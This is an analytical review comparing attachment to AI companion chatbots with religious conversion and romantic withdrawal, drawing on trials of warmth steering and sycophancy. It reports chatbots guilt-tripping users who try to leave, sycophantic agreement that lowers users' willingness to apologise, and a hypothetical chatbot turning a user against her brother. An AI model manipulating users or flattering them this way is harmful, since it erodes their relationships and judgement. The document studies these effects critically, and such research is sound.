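Many members of new religious movements leave within a few years. Barker estimated that 30,000 or more people may have passed through the Unification Church in the West during the 1970s, although it never had more than 10,000 full-time members there. Greil and Rudy said the church had trouble keeping people because it was hard to maintain a boundary between members and everyone else. The church's own work probably made this harder, since members who raised funds and recruited in the street constantly met people who did not share their beliefs.

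New relationships could also compete with the movement. Many who joined in the early 1970s were married with children by the mid-1980s. Barker observed that people who had once happily gone on missions thousands of miles from home became less willing to go when it affected their partners and children. Some of those partners presumably belonged to the movement too, so even ties between members could limit how much they would give to it.

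Some parents tried to restore outside influence by having their adult children "deprogrammed", which meant having them kidnapped and held until they renounced the group. Barker drew on studies of former members by researchers including Stuart Wright, Norman Skonovd and Trudy Solomon to compare people who had been deprogrammed with people who had left on their own. Those who left on their own condemned their former groups considerably less. Perhaps deprogrammers had taught the others to see themselves as victims, or perhaps parents took such drastic action mainly in the worst cases. Either way, people who rely on deprogrammed members' accounts will get an unusually harsh picture of a movement.

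Barker's account of a woman she calls Amy shows how isolation can make leaving harder. Amy joined an authoritarian movement through a yoga class and went to prison for her part in an attempted hijacking. The movement cut her off from family and former friends, and she came to believe she had nowhere else to turn. It also isolated members from one another: when people grew too close, it sent them to different parts of the world. Amy felt she had a personal relationship with the guru, who spoke to her in dreams, though he almost certainly did not know she existed.

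Because members could not confide in one another, Amy had little chance to find out whether anyone else had doubts. Barker compared her to the students in Solomon Asch's experiments, who judged the length of lines while everyone else in the room deliberately gave the same wrong answer. Many of the students went along with the group, but they were far more likely to answer correctly if just one other person did.

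Something similar happened in the spiritualist group that Smith and Stewart studied. One evening the researcher appeared to channel a spirit and then tried to convince the others that no spirit had been involved. The leader insisted that one had, and praised the researcher's talent as a medium. At the end of the session, another member confessed that she hadn't channelled a spirit either, and asked, "Do you think any of this is real?"

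## Where a chatbot fits the conversion model and where it does not

Later tests supported two conditions in Lofland and Stark's model well, an emotional bond with a member and frequent contact with the group. A chatbot can offer a bond and frequent contact far more easily than a missionary can. But most chatbot users don't join a group or learn a doctrine, so it is less clear what they would convert to.

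### The bond, the contact and the daily interpretation

Users of companion apps can become very attached. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a survey in which Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than a close friend. Only family members ranked higher. ChatGPT users who were asked a similar question ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Most people who seek companionship from AI use general-purpose assistants, so the typical bond is probably weaker than the Replika survey suggests. But many of the ChatGPT users surveyed may never have used it for companionship.

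The bond can also form quickly. A chatbot replies within seconds, never has to leave, and rarely criticises. A user can describe a failing marriage on the first evening without worrying that mutual friends will hear about it.

Frequent contact is just as easy, because the user needs only a phone and doesn't have to move in with anyone. De Freitas summarises interviews with 14 Replika users, who talked to the app daily for anything from a few minutes to several hours. Some kept it open while they worked.

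A chatbot can also interpret the day's events, as believers did for new members of the Unification Church, though without a religious framework. If a friend hasn't answered a message by midnight, the chatbot may suggest that the friend is busy or agree with the user that the friend has been neglectful for months. There may be nobody else awake to offer another view, and the user can have a conversation like this every night.

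In the original study, contact turned existing belief into commitment but did not convert anyone by itself. If a user has not adopted a new belief, hours of daily conversation with a chatbot may produce only a strong habit.

The condition about outside ties fits some users much better than others. Greil and Rudy found that converts lost outside ties in groups that were both stigmatised and demanded a new way of life. Asking ChatGPT for advice is not stigmatised, and nobody has to leave a job or a family to do it. If the same pattern applies to chatbots, most users should keep their friends. Someone who is in love with a chatbot and expects ridicule is at greater risk of losing theirs. Such a user may never hear an objection because they tell nobody, as the German immigrant did not tell his mother about his new faith.

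### What a convert has and a chatbot user lacks

Most converts to the American Buddhist movement knew a member before they joined. One of the main reasons people join religious movements is that joining brings them closer to people they already like. This reason doesn't apply to chatbots, because even if a colleague recommends the app, the user's bond is with the chatbot rather than the colleague.

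Converts also gain new friends. They may lose touch with old ones, but they still have people to eat with, who notice if they stop coming. A user who withdraws from friends has only the chatbot. The pressure to conform is weaker without a group, but the loss of company could be greater. The user also has no fellow member who might admit to doubts, as one of the spiritualists did, unless they join an online community of users.

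The demands differ as well. The sociologist Rosabeth Kanter listed the ways communal groups keep members committed. According to teaching notes from Virginia Commonwealth University, members go without things they want, invest money and labour, separate themselves from outsiders, share property and daily routines, and let the group monitor their behaviour. Companion apps require little of this. A monthly subscription is a much smaller commitment than handing over one's wages, and no app requires its users to go out and raise funds. Users do invest time, and someone who has spent a year shaping a character may be reluctant to abandon it.

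The same notes define conversion partly by the group's role in certifying the change as legitimate. A chatbot will probably encourage a user who tells it about a new calling, but no congregation will hold the user to it or correct the user's errors in doctrine.

### Whether engagement and agreement can replace a recruiter and a doctrine

A defender of the comparison could answer that the company does the recruiting. Many companies earn more when people use their apps for longer. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists commercial incentives and training for engagement among the possible causes of harm. It notes that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, which found that chatbots on all five put emotional pressure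 on users who tried to leave, with messages such as "I exist solely for you, remember?"

This is a good reply about keeping users, but it is less convincing about conversion, because a company and a missionary want different things. Lester wanted to change what people believed and how they lived. A company can profit just as well from a user with a dozen friends if the user keeps coming back. It gains from isolation only if friends take up time the user would otherwise spend on the app. A user who stays online another ten minutes out of guilt has not changed any belief.

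Still, a chatbot can cause harm that nobody at the company intended. If training rewards long conversations, and belittling a user's friends makes conversations longer, training could make the chatbot do it more often. Knox and colleagues give the example of a companion that jealously discourages contact with other people, but they present their causal claims as hypotheses for others to test.

A chatbot may repeat the user's own ideas with approval, whether or not the approval is warranted, a tendency called sycophancy. The Unification Church, by contrast, taught a doctrine that existed before the recruits arrived and that members expected everyone to accept. Approval mostly makes people surer of what they already think, which is not conversion in Lofland and Stark's sense.

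Approval can have a greater effect when the user and the chatbot develop an idea together. Someone who starts with a hunch about physics and receives encouragement over thousands of messages could end up with a theory meant to explain everything, and with a new role as its discoverer. This seems to have happened to the user who tried to found a church. The finished belief is then new to the user, even though no missionary taught it.

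A user can also lose touch with people without adopting a broad theory of the world. A woman who complains to a chatbot about her sister every evening, and reads each time that her feelings are valid, may come to treat the sister's objections as further proof of hostility. The soldier in Oklahoma treated his mother's letter in much the same way, but he needed a doctrine and the example of other members to do it, while the woman would need only a settled opinion of her sister. The chatbot's agreement is therefore a better substitute for a movement's way of explaining objections than for its whole worldview.

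### Selection and displacement

A user's circle can also shrink for more ordinary reasons, such as a move or a divorce. Some people start using a chatbot when this is already happening, and their contact with friends may keep falling after they install the app. This selection effect can make the app look responsible for a loss it did not cause.

De Freitas notes that people are more likely to form bonds with non-companions such as objects and celebrities when the people close to them do not reliably provide security. If the same is true of chatbots, the most attached users will tend to be those who already had the worst relationships. This selection effect would make even a strong correlation between attachment and isolation weak evidence that attachment isolates people.

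Under displacement, the chatbot reduces contact with other people by an amount that depends on what the user gives up. If someone chats for ten hours a week and nine of those hours replace television, they lose only one hour with other people. Requests for help can matter more than hours, because friends often stay in touch by asking each other for advice. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which a third had chosen an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation, though many of them may still see their friends every day at school.

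### What happens when people fall in love

People see less of their friends when they fall in love, even when no chatbot or new religion is involved. Researchers call this dyadic withdrawal, because the couple, or dyad, turns inward. According to the review of early studies in Hyun Joo Kim's *Social Networks and Development of Close Relationships* (1989), Johnson and Leslie found limited support for the idea in 1982 when they compared couples at different stages of their relationships. Partners withdrew only from people they were not close to.

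Later research estimated how many close confidants people lose when they enter a romantic relationship. In 2010 Time's *Science Says* reported preliminary results from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar. People typically had five close confidants, but those in a romantic relationship had four, including the new partner, which makes a loss of two. DePaulo (2010), in *Dating, moving in, and losing contact with friends*, gave different figures for the same research: single people had about six people to turn to in a crisis, and people in a relationship had about four, not counting the partner.

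In their analysis of 540 online respondents, Burton-Chellew and Dunbar also put the loss at nearly two people. It fell about equally on relatives and others, so it was closer to one relative and one friend than to the "two friends" reported in headlines. About 9% of the sample, or 49 people, had an extra romantic partner they could call on for help, and their networks were no smaller than those of people with one partner. This suggests that a married person who adds a chatbot romance need not lose more friends, but the group was small and the extra partners were presumably human.

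*Friendship Networks over the Life Course* (Kalmijn, 2003) found a similar pattern in Dutch data, with circles of friends shrinking mainly when people started dating and when they married. In DePaulo's summary of the research, single men had contact with a close friend about 14 times a month, compared with 5 times for men whose children had left home. The figures for women were 13 and 6. These gaps exaggerate the effect of romance, since the parents were also much older.

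DePaulo warned that both Dunbar and the Dutch research had compared different people at a single point in time. *Romantic relationship formation, maintenance and changes in personal networks* (2015), a German study, followed the same 6,640 people, aged 16 to 39, using data from 2008 and 2011. Their contacts outside the family fell after a relationship began but increased again after two years of dating. This is better evidence about cause, and it suggests that much of the withdrawal is temporary. A study that follows new chatbot users for a few months could therefore find a real decline but miss a later recovery.

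The speed of a romance may also affect how much a couple withdraws from other people. *Courtship types*, which relied on newlyweds' memories of their courtships, found that couples generally did more together and less with others as they became more involved. This pattern was weaker in couples with prolonged courtships than in those who had committed quickly. If attachment to a chatbot works similarly, bonds that form within days could lead to sharper withdrawal. However, couples who marry quickly have other reasons to be busy, which might explain some of the difference.

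A human partner also brings new people into someone's network. In a study Kim describes, casually dating partners shared 30% of their network, while engaged couples shared 77%. For *Stability and Change in Newlyweds' Social Networks Over the First Years of Marriage* (2022), Haggerty, Du and colleagues interviewed 231 newly married couples from low-income neighbourhoods in Texas three times over 18 months. In-laws became a larger share of both spouses' networks, and friends became a smaller share of husbands' networks. The share of people who provided support did not change. Each spouse had to name 24 people every time, so the study could not show whether their networks shrank.

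A chatbot has no parents or friends to introduce. If people withdrew from friends for a chatbot as they do for a human partner, they would not gain a partner's friends and family in return.

The sociologist Lewis Coser called institutions "greedy" when they make exclusive claims on people's time and energy and press them to cut other ties. The term covers both marriages and religious movements. Kim and Dew (2016), in *Marital Investments and Community Involvement*, tested the idea on 1,368 American married couples, using volunteering to measure outside involvement. When wives saw marriage mainly as a bond between soulmates, both spouses volunteered less. But husbands who spent more time alone with their wives volunteered more.

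The study was about volunteering, not friendship, and it can't establish cause, but it gives researchers a reason to ask chatbot users what they think the relationship should be, as well as how many hours they spend on it. A chatbot becomes greedy in Coser's sense if it presses the user to give up other people, or if the user comes to believe that loyalty requires this; heavy use alone isn't enough.

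### Attachment and the wish to care for the chatbot

Attachment theory, first developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, holds that people in distress seek out someone who seems protective. Attachment has four signs: people try to stay close to the other, suffer when separated, turn to the other for comfort, and feel secure enough to explore the world. De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four. He proposes that companions are "hyper attachment objects", which provoke these responses unusually strongly because they seem empathetic, validate feelings, do not judge, and are always available.

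In his comparison, other people are not always available or free of judgement, and pets do not offer empathy or validation. These differences do not show how strong the bond with a chatbot is. When researchers asked Replika users how much they would mourn various losses, the users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, but less than a pet. The evidence so far suggests that the bond is unusually strong for software.

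Attachment theory does not predict that attached users will withdraw from people. Someone with a secure attachment should find it easier to meet others, as a child explores more confidently with a parent nearby. De Freitas considers the evidence for this benefit the most tentative of the four.

De Freitas's more original suggestion is that people may give a chatbot care that they would otherwise have given to family or friends. Chatbots can appear lonely or hurt, and users may feel responsible for them. Knox and colleagues reproduce a Reddit post in which a Replika user worried about how the companion would manage if the two could no longer talk. De Freitas predicts that guilt and a sense of responsibility will help explain withdrawal from other people even after researchers account for how much comfort users seek. If he is right, users might neglect their friends to care for a chatbot without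 thinking any less of those friends.

### How the explanations differ in what they predict

The table compares selection, displacement, dyadic withdrawal and a conversion-like process. It leaves out attachment, which explains why a bond forms but is compatible with every account of what happens to the user's other relationships. The table's predictions for chatbots are inferences from research on couples and converts.

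| | Selection | Displacement | Dyadic withdrawal | Conversion-like process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | People already isolated or losing contact | Heavy users, attached or not | Users who treat the chatbot as a partner | Attached users who adopt a new outlook, especially if few people are close enough to object |
| Does contact with people fall? | Not because of the chatbot | Yes, in line with the time or requests for help it replaces | Yes, mostly with less close friends, and perhaps temporarily | Yes, most of all with people who object |
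| Must the chatbot speak against others? | No | No | No | Not necessarily, but it must at least support the user in dismissing them |
| Do beliefs change? | No | No | Only about the relationship | Yes, about other people and the user's own identity |
| What happens when the chatbot is taken away? | Contact stays low, and the user may feel lonelier | Contact recovers as time and requests return to people | The user grieves, then contact gradually recovers | The user grieves, and contact stays low while the new beliefs last |

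Some of these outcomes fit more than one explanation. Grief shows that a bond existed, but not whether it was more like a romance or a conversion. Contact that stays low is consistent with both selection and conversion, so researchers also need to know whether the user's opinion of other people changed. Displacement can also have lasting effects, because friends who haven't had a call in months may no longer be available.

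### One user under each explanation

In January, a hypothetical woman named Helen sees friends eight times a month and phones her brother Mark every Sunday. In February she starts talking to a chatbot at night. By June she sees friends three times a month and has not phoned Mark for weeks.

If selection explains Helen's case, she turned to the chatbot because her evenings were suddenly empty. Her closest friend had taken a job abroad in January, and most of the others had been that friend's friends. Mark has a new baby and rarely answers his phone. Helen would have seen just as little of everyone by June without the chatbot, and deleting it would make her evenings quieter without leading her to see people more.

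In the displacement case, she likes everyone as much as before. But she talks to the chatbot on Sunday evenings, when she used to phone Mark, and she asks it about her landlord rather than asking a friend who knows about housing. She doesn't think of it as a companion. When the service fails one Sunday, she phones Mark and they talk for an hour.

If Helen's case is one of dyadic withdrawal, she is in love with the chatbot. She skips the pub quiz and a colleague's birthday to spend time with it, though she still has dinner with her closest friend. Mark hears from her less often, but if he asked, she would say she was happy and had been meaning to ring. If the romance goes the way it did for the German couples, she will gradually return to the quiz in a year or two.

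A conversion-like process begins when Mark tells Helen on the phone that he is worried about her. She describes the call to the chatbot, which replies that he has always tried to control her. Over the following weeks she goes back through their childhood and finds more and more evidence of this. She decides that her friends never listened to her either, and starts to describe February as the month she woke up. When Mark apologises, she takes it as another attempt to control her. If the company shuts the chatbot down, she looks for another one instead of phoning Mark.

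In June, Helen would report the same number of meetings and calls under all four explanations. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know when her contact began to fall, what the chatbot wrote about Mark, and whether she phoned him once the chatbot was gone. The explanations can also apply one after another. Helen might start using the chatbot because her friend moved away, stop phoning Mark because she is busy chatting, and begin to resent him only when he complains about it.

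## Experiments that change how the chatbot behaves

Researchers can test whether a chatbot's manner affects its users by randomly assigning people to chatbots that behave differently. The main trials have varied either sycophancy or relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning displays of personality, feeling and interest in the user that invite a relationship. Because assignment is random, existing differences between users are unlikely to explain the results.

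### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to vary relationship-seeking behaviour. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is another list that researchers add to these while the model is running to change its replies in a particular way. The team trained theirs on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a reply that invited a relationship with one that avoided it. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the inviting replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely.

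The researchers made five chatbots, ranging from warm to cold and formal, by adding all or half of the vector, leaving the model unchanged, or subtracting half or all of it. The warm ones joked, expressed feelings and even claimed to have had experiences of their own. The researchers used the vector instead of simply instructing a chatbot to be friendly because users can undo such an instruction by asking the chatbot to behave differently. In simulations, such requests moved instructed chatbots by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, but moved chatbots steered with the vector by less than a quarter of a point.

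For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults and randomly assigned each of them one of the five chatbots for four weeks of weekday conversations. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later. Most outcomes were ratings from 0 to 100, and the main analysis compared the two warm chatbots with the two cold ones.

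### Wanting without liking

After the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people tired of the warm chatbots and came to like the cold ones more. On average, they did not find the warm ones more helpful.

Warm chatbots did, however, increase attachment. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. These ratings were 6 points higher with the warm chatbots and rose faster over the month. People who had used a warm chatbot were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, again by about 6 points. A single session with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on that inclination a month later.

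Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it. A smoker may crave cigarettes that she hardly enjoys any more. The researchers saw signs of this pattern in 23% of participants, whose sadness at parting from the chatbot grew over the month while their enjoyment fell. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person would show the pattern. When they compared people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot to people who discussed policy with a cold one, they estimated one more person for every 11.

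"Wanting" may be too strong a word for what the trial measured. Separation distress rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot permanently, and people can be sad about a goodbye without craving another conversation. The 23% also includes people whose ratings changed only slightly. The trial is better evidence that the chatbot's behaviour caused a bond, because it randomly assigned how warm each person's chatbot would be.

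At the end of the month, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. Of those who reached this point, 44% said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as among people who had only one session. But there was no clear difference between the warm and cold chatbots overall, so this behaviour is better evidence that attachment grows with exposure than that warmth has an effect.

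People who use a chatbot outside a scheduled study also come back more often when it is warm. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a Singapore-based chatbot platform, a warm or neutral version for 18 days. After their first visit, people with the warm version had 49% more sessions that began with companionship, emotional talk or other socialising. Warmth increased visits of all kinds by 3% in the first six days and by 30% in the last six, although the evidence that its effect differed between those periods was fairly weak.

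This suggests that people kept wanting to talk to the chatbot, but Li and colleagues did not measure whether they still enjoyed the conversations. The 49% increase is also from a low base. The average user had fewer than two sessions, and warmth raised the share who returned for any social session by only 1.2 percentage points. Many people evidently tried the chatbot once and left, whether or not it was warm.

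### Too much warmth puts people off

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the half-strength warm chatbot was the most engaging and produced the most attachment and the strongest wish for future companionship. The full-strength version scored lower on all three. The researchers compared this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human.

*CompanionSim* (2026) offers some support. Its annotators read simulated conversations and liked chatbots less when they displayed companionship behaviours. But affection can seem stranger to someone reading the conversation than to the person receiving it.

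The peak at moderate warmth matters because ordinary chatbots may already be close to it. When the researchers scored 100 models on the same scale, the median model released in 2025 scored the same as a model with a little over a quarter of the steering vector added. A company that adjusts its chatbot to suit users' preferences could therefore end up near the version users become most attached to, without trying to make anyone dependent. It would have no reason to make the warmest version, which users like less.

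### Memory, friendship and consciousness

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, remembering earlier conversations did little to make a chatbot seem like a friend. Participants clearly noticed when their chatbot did this, but they did not like it any more and rated it only 3 points closer to a friend on a scale from tool to friend. Warmth moved the same rating by 14 points. Warm chatbots without memory also gave people a stronger impression of being remembered than cold ones did.

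In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. People felt closer to the chatbot over time, but those whose chatbot remembered previous conversations felt no closer than those whose chatbot didn't. Memory may matter more after a year, when there is much more to remember.

The warm chatbots also changed what people believed about AI. After four weeks, their users rated AI assistants 11 points higher on how conscious they seem, and 5 points higher on whether they really are conscious and have feelings. Most participants still thought that AI assistants are not conscious. A single session did not produce a lasting change in the belief that AI really is conscious, so repeated contact seems to matter here, as it did among religious converts. This is a change of opinion rather than a conversion,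 and the trial's published results do not cover whether people changed how they saw themselves or their families.

Kirk and colleagues also measured depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the four weeks. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. They estimated that it improved social health by 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.10. A warm chatbot can therefore make people more attached within a month without making them noticeably lonelier than a cold one would. It did not make them less lonely either, even though they felt slightly better right after talking to it.

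### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

Steering the chatbot towards warmth also made it more sycophantic. In tests across a slightly wider range of settings, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at the cold end to 89% at the warm end. Some of the apparent effects of warmth may therefore come from the chatbot agreeing with users more.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied how much a chatbot agreed with users while keeping the instructions about tone the same. The sycophantic chatbot supported the user's view, while the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides. Some participants used a challenging chatbot that argued back. The five studies involved 3,075 people in the United States.

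The first of these studies asked 228 people what they wanted when they needed advice. They valued care and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI system, but valued practical information about equally from both. In another study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one felt that they received more care and validation, which people usually look for in their friends, but no more information.

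A further 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, then discussed their situation with a chatbot. After talking to the sycophantic version, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough. Both effects were small, and the researchers did not measure how the next conversation with that person went.

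For the longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 chatbot conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do harm. Users of the sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. Their preference for friends and family over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than that of people who used the neutral chatbot.

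They were also less satisfied with their social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot. The difference is small. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen user of the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic one about 56% of the time.

The researchers think people were comparing their friends with the chatbot. Users of the neutral version felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, but for users of the sycophantic version the gap was only 0.13 points. The sycophantic version did not make users feel significantly less understood by other people, so their friends may have seemed worse only by comparison. This explanation is less certain than the fall in satisfaction, because the researchers could randomise which chatbot people used but not how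 understood they felt.

Akbulut and colleagues also found that after five days, people were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice if their chatbot had no personal information about them or remembered only their conversations. People whose chatbot instead used answers from a long questionnaire remained as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. The researchers suggest that this kind of chatbot seems more like a machine, which makes it a less natural substitute for a person. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the decline might have come from discussing relationship problems five days in a row.

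### Whether friends lost their influence

In the conversion research, distance, silence or a new way of explaining objections stopped outside ties from holding someone back. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign of distance. Users of the sycophantic chatbot spent about as much time with other people as users of the neutral one, and the difference of 0.03 standard deviations could easily be due to chance. Their friends therefore had about as many opportunities to notice that something was wrong and say so.

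In a separate study of 1,099 people, the researchers tested whether a sycophantic chatbot makes users think worse of the people they are in conflict with. After one conversation, its users blamed the other person no more than users of a neutral chatbot did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This matters because the soldier in Oklahoma could dismiss his mother's objections only once he had a new explanation for them. Someone who finds her brother a little tiresome but doesn't think worse of his motives can still listen when he says he is worried.

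Together, these two results count against neutralisation and are consistent with a change in what people expect from conversation. They do not rule out a slower process, because the study of blame involved a single conversation, whereas the hypothetical Helen came to distrust her brother over several weeks.

It is more plausible that people would leave things unsaid. A man who feels he has already talked enough about quitting his job with the chatbot may not mention it to his wife until he has resigned. Even if they have dinner together every night, she would have no chance to object beforehand. Ibrahim and colleagues' results on effort and on having talked enough give some support to this idea, but they don't establish that people kept anything from their friends.

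People with few outside ties were easier to recruit into new religious movements, but the sycophantic chatbot's effect on where people wanted to seek advice was no stronger among those with weaker social networks. This may be because preferring a chatbot's advice is a much smaller step than joining a movement, so close friends do less to prevent it.

People may also choose this influence for themselves. In the last of the five studies, 500 people tried the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. But each trial conversation had only three turns, and in the UK, people's early enthusiasm for the warm chatbots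 faded considerably within a month.

### After one conversation about a quarrel

A chatbot's agreement can also make someone less willing to repair a relationship. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people in the United States to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version endorsed what they had done, and the other did not. People who talked to the sycophantic version were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

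The researchers also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in a conflict. Half of those in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those in the other condition. Writing a letter for a study is easier than making a real apology, but it resembles a real apology more than a rating on a scale does.

Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A sycophantic chatbot may therefore make reconciliation less likely without criticising anyone, by keeping users focused on themselves. It also encourages users to look outside themselves for the causes of their troubles, whereas the American Buddhists learned to look for those causes in themselves, and some said that this improved their relationships.

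Cheng and colleagues also tested whether a friendly tone explained the effect. In an experiment in which 804 people considered imaginary conflicts, agreement had much the same effect whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. In another experiment, believing that the reply came from a person rather than AI made no detectable difference. A chatbot's agreement can therefore influence people who are not attached to it and do not mistake it for a person.

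People can refuse to apologise without thinking any worse of the other person, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that a sycophantic chatbot did not increase blame. Ibrahim and colleagues also compared the sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with one that disapproved of what the user had done. Some of the difference in willingness to apologise may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot persuading people that they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

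If the effect persists outside the laboratory, people could lose friends in a way that neither conversion nor displacement describes. A woman who feels entirely justified after a quarrel may wait for her friend to apologise while the friend waits for her. The friendship could then end even if neither of them prefers a chatbot's company. The trial did not follow participants' relationships afterwards, so it can't show how often this happens.

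### What short, scheduled trials leave out

Three or four weeks is long enough to detect a change in attitude, but friendships usually take longer to fade. Someone who sees an old friend every two months might not have missed a meeting by the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial. A short trial could also miss a later recovery like that of the young German couples.

The scheduled conversations also took little time. Twenty ten-minute weekday conversations add up to less than three and a half hours in a month, and some people talk to a companion for that long in one day. These trials are therefore a poor test of whether companions displace time with other people, because participants could easily fit in both.

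Payment gave participants a reason to continue even if they lost interest. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour plus bonuses, and Ibrahim and colleagues gave a $10 bonus for finishing their three-week study. A fixed schedule also prevents researchers from seeing who would have stopped after two days and who would have stayed up until three in the morning talking to the chatbot. The field experiment on Agnes AI avoids both problems, but its researchers did not measure users' contact with other people.

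People who start using a chatbot because they are grieving may respond more strongly to warmth than these participants did, or benefit more from it. Results from British and American volunteers also may not apply in other cultures. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), a randomised experiment with 2,400 people in several countries, making one aspect of a chatbot more humanlike had almost no effect in some places.

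A comparison between two chatbots also cannot reveal an effect that both of them have. Researchers can detect such an effect only with trials that assign people to use a chatbot or stop using one. None of the chatbots in the trials described above had instructions to criticise users' friends or demand loyalty from users, so the finding that agreement did not increase blame is only weak evidence about a chatbot that tells Helen her brother has always tried to control her.

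## Experiments that assign chatbot use or take it away

Researchers have compared chatbot use with very different alternatives, including word games, YouTube videos, conversations with strangers, and two weeks without AI. Everyone in one of the larger trials used ChatGPT, so it had no such comparison.

### A month of daily conversations with ChatGPT

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to type, to speak with a chatbot that had a neutral voice, or to speak with one that had a more expressive voice. They also randomised the topic. Some people received personal prompts, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, and others impersonal ones, such as how historical events had shaped technology. The rest talked about whatever they liked.

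Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, analysed the 981 people who kept to the schedule and answered the surveys. By the end of the month, they were slightly less lonely than at the start but also socialised slightly less. Neither change is strong evidence of ChatGPT's effect, because the trial had no group without AI. The researchers noted that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

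People who talked to ChatGPT longer each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier answers. These associations were small, and participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might have chatted more and felt lonelier as a result.

In the March 2025 version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that people who spoke to ChatGPT fared slightly better than people who typed, for the same amount of time spent on it. But people with the expressive voice talked for about six minutes a day, while people who typed spent about four. Holding time equal therefore means comparing keener typists with more reluctant talkers, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. In the October 2025 revision, the researchers detected no significant effects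 of the assigned conditions.

The average participant spent just over five minutes a day with ChatGPT, although one person averaged nearly 28. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) also found uneven use outside the trial. In more than 3 million conversations, a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. If a chatbot seriously affects only a few people, the average result of a trial like this could look harmless.

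### Whom people would choose to confide in

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with a chatbot, a person, or both. They asked before and after the month and compared the answers.

| Assigned topic | Chose a chatbot, before and after | Chose a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
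| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Talking to ChatGPT about history or technology made almost no difference to whether people chose a chatbot or a person to talk to about their troubles. After a month of personal conversations, the share choosing a chatbot was about 12 percentage points higher, and the share choosing a person was about 10 points lower. This trial result comes closest to what the comparison with conversion predicts, because participants became less inclined to take their troubles to other people. Still, nearly three-quarters of the personal group would have talked to a person, and the researchers did not record whom participants actually confided in.

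Members of the open-ended group did not have to discuss anything personal, and only about 10% of their conversations were mainly emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group. Yet the share who chose a chatbot rose almost as much. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), a commentary on the same trial, Shi, Fang and colleagues argue that people often start relying on AI for comfort by accident. Someone who asks for help with an apology to a partner may end up describing the argument and find the reply kind. But fewer people stopped choosing a person in the open-ended group than in the personal group, and the difference between the open-ended and impersonal groups could be due to chance. Many members of the open-ended group seem to have added a chatbot to the people they would talk to without dropping anyone.

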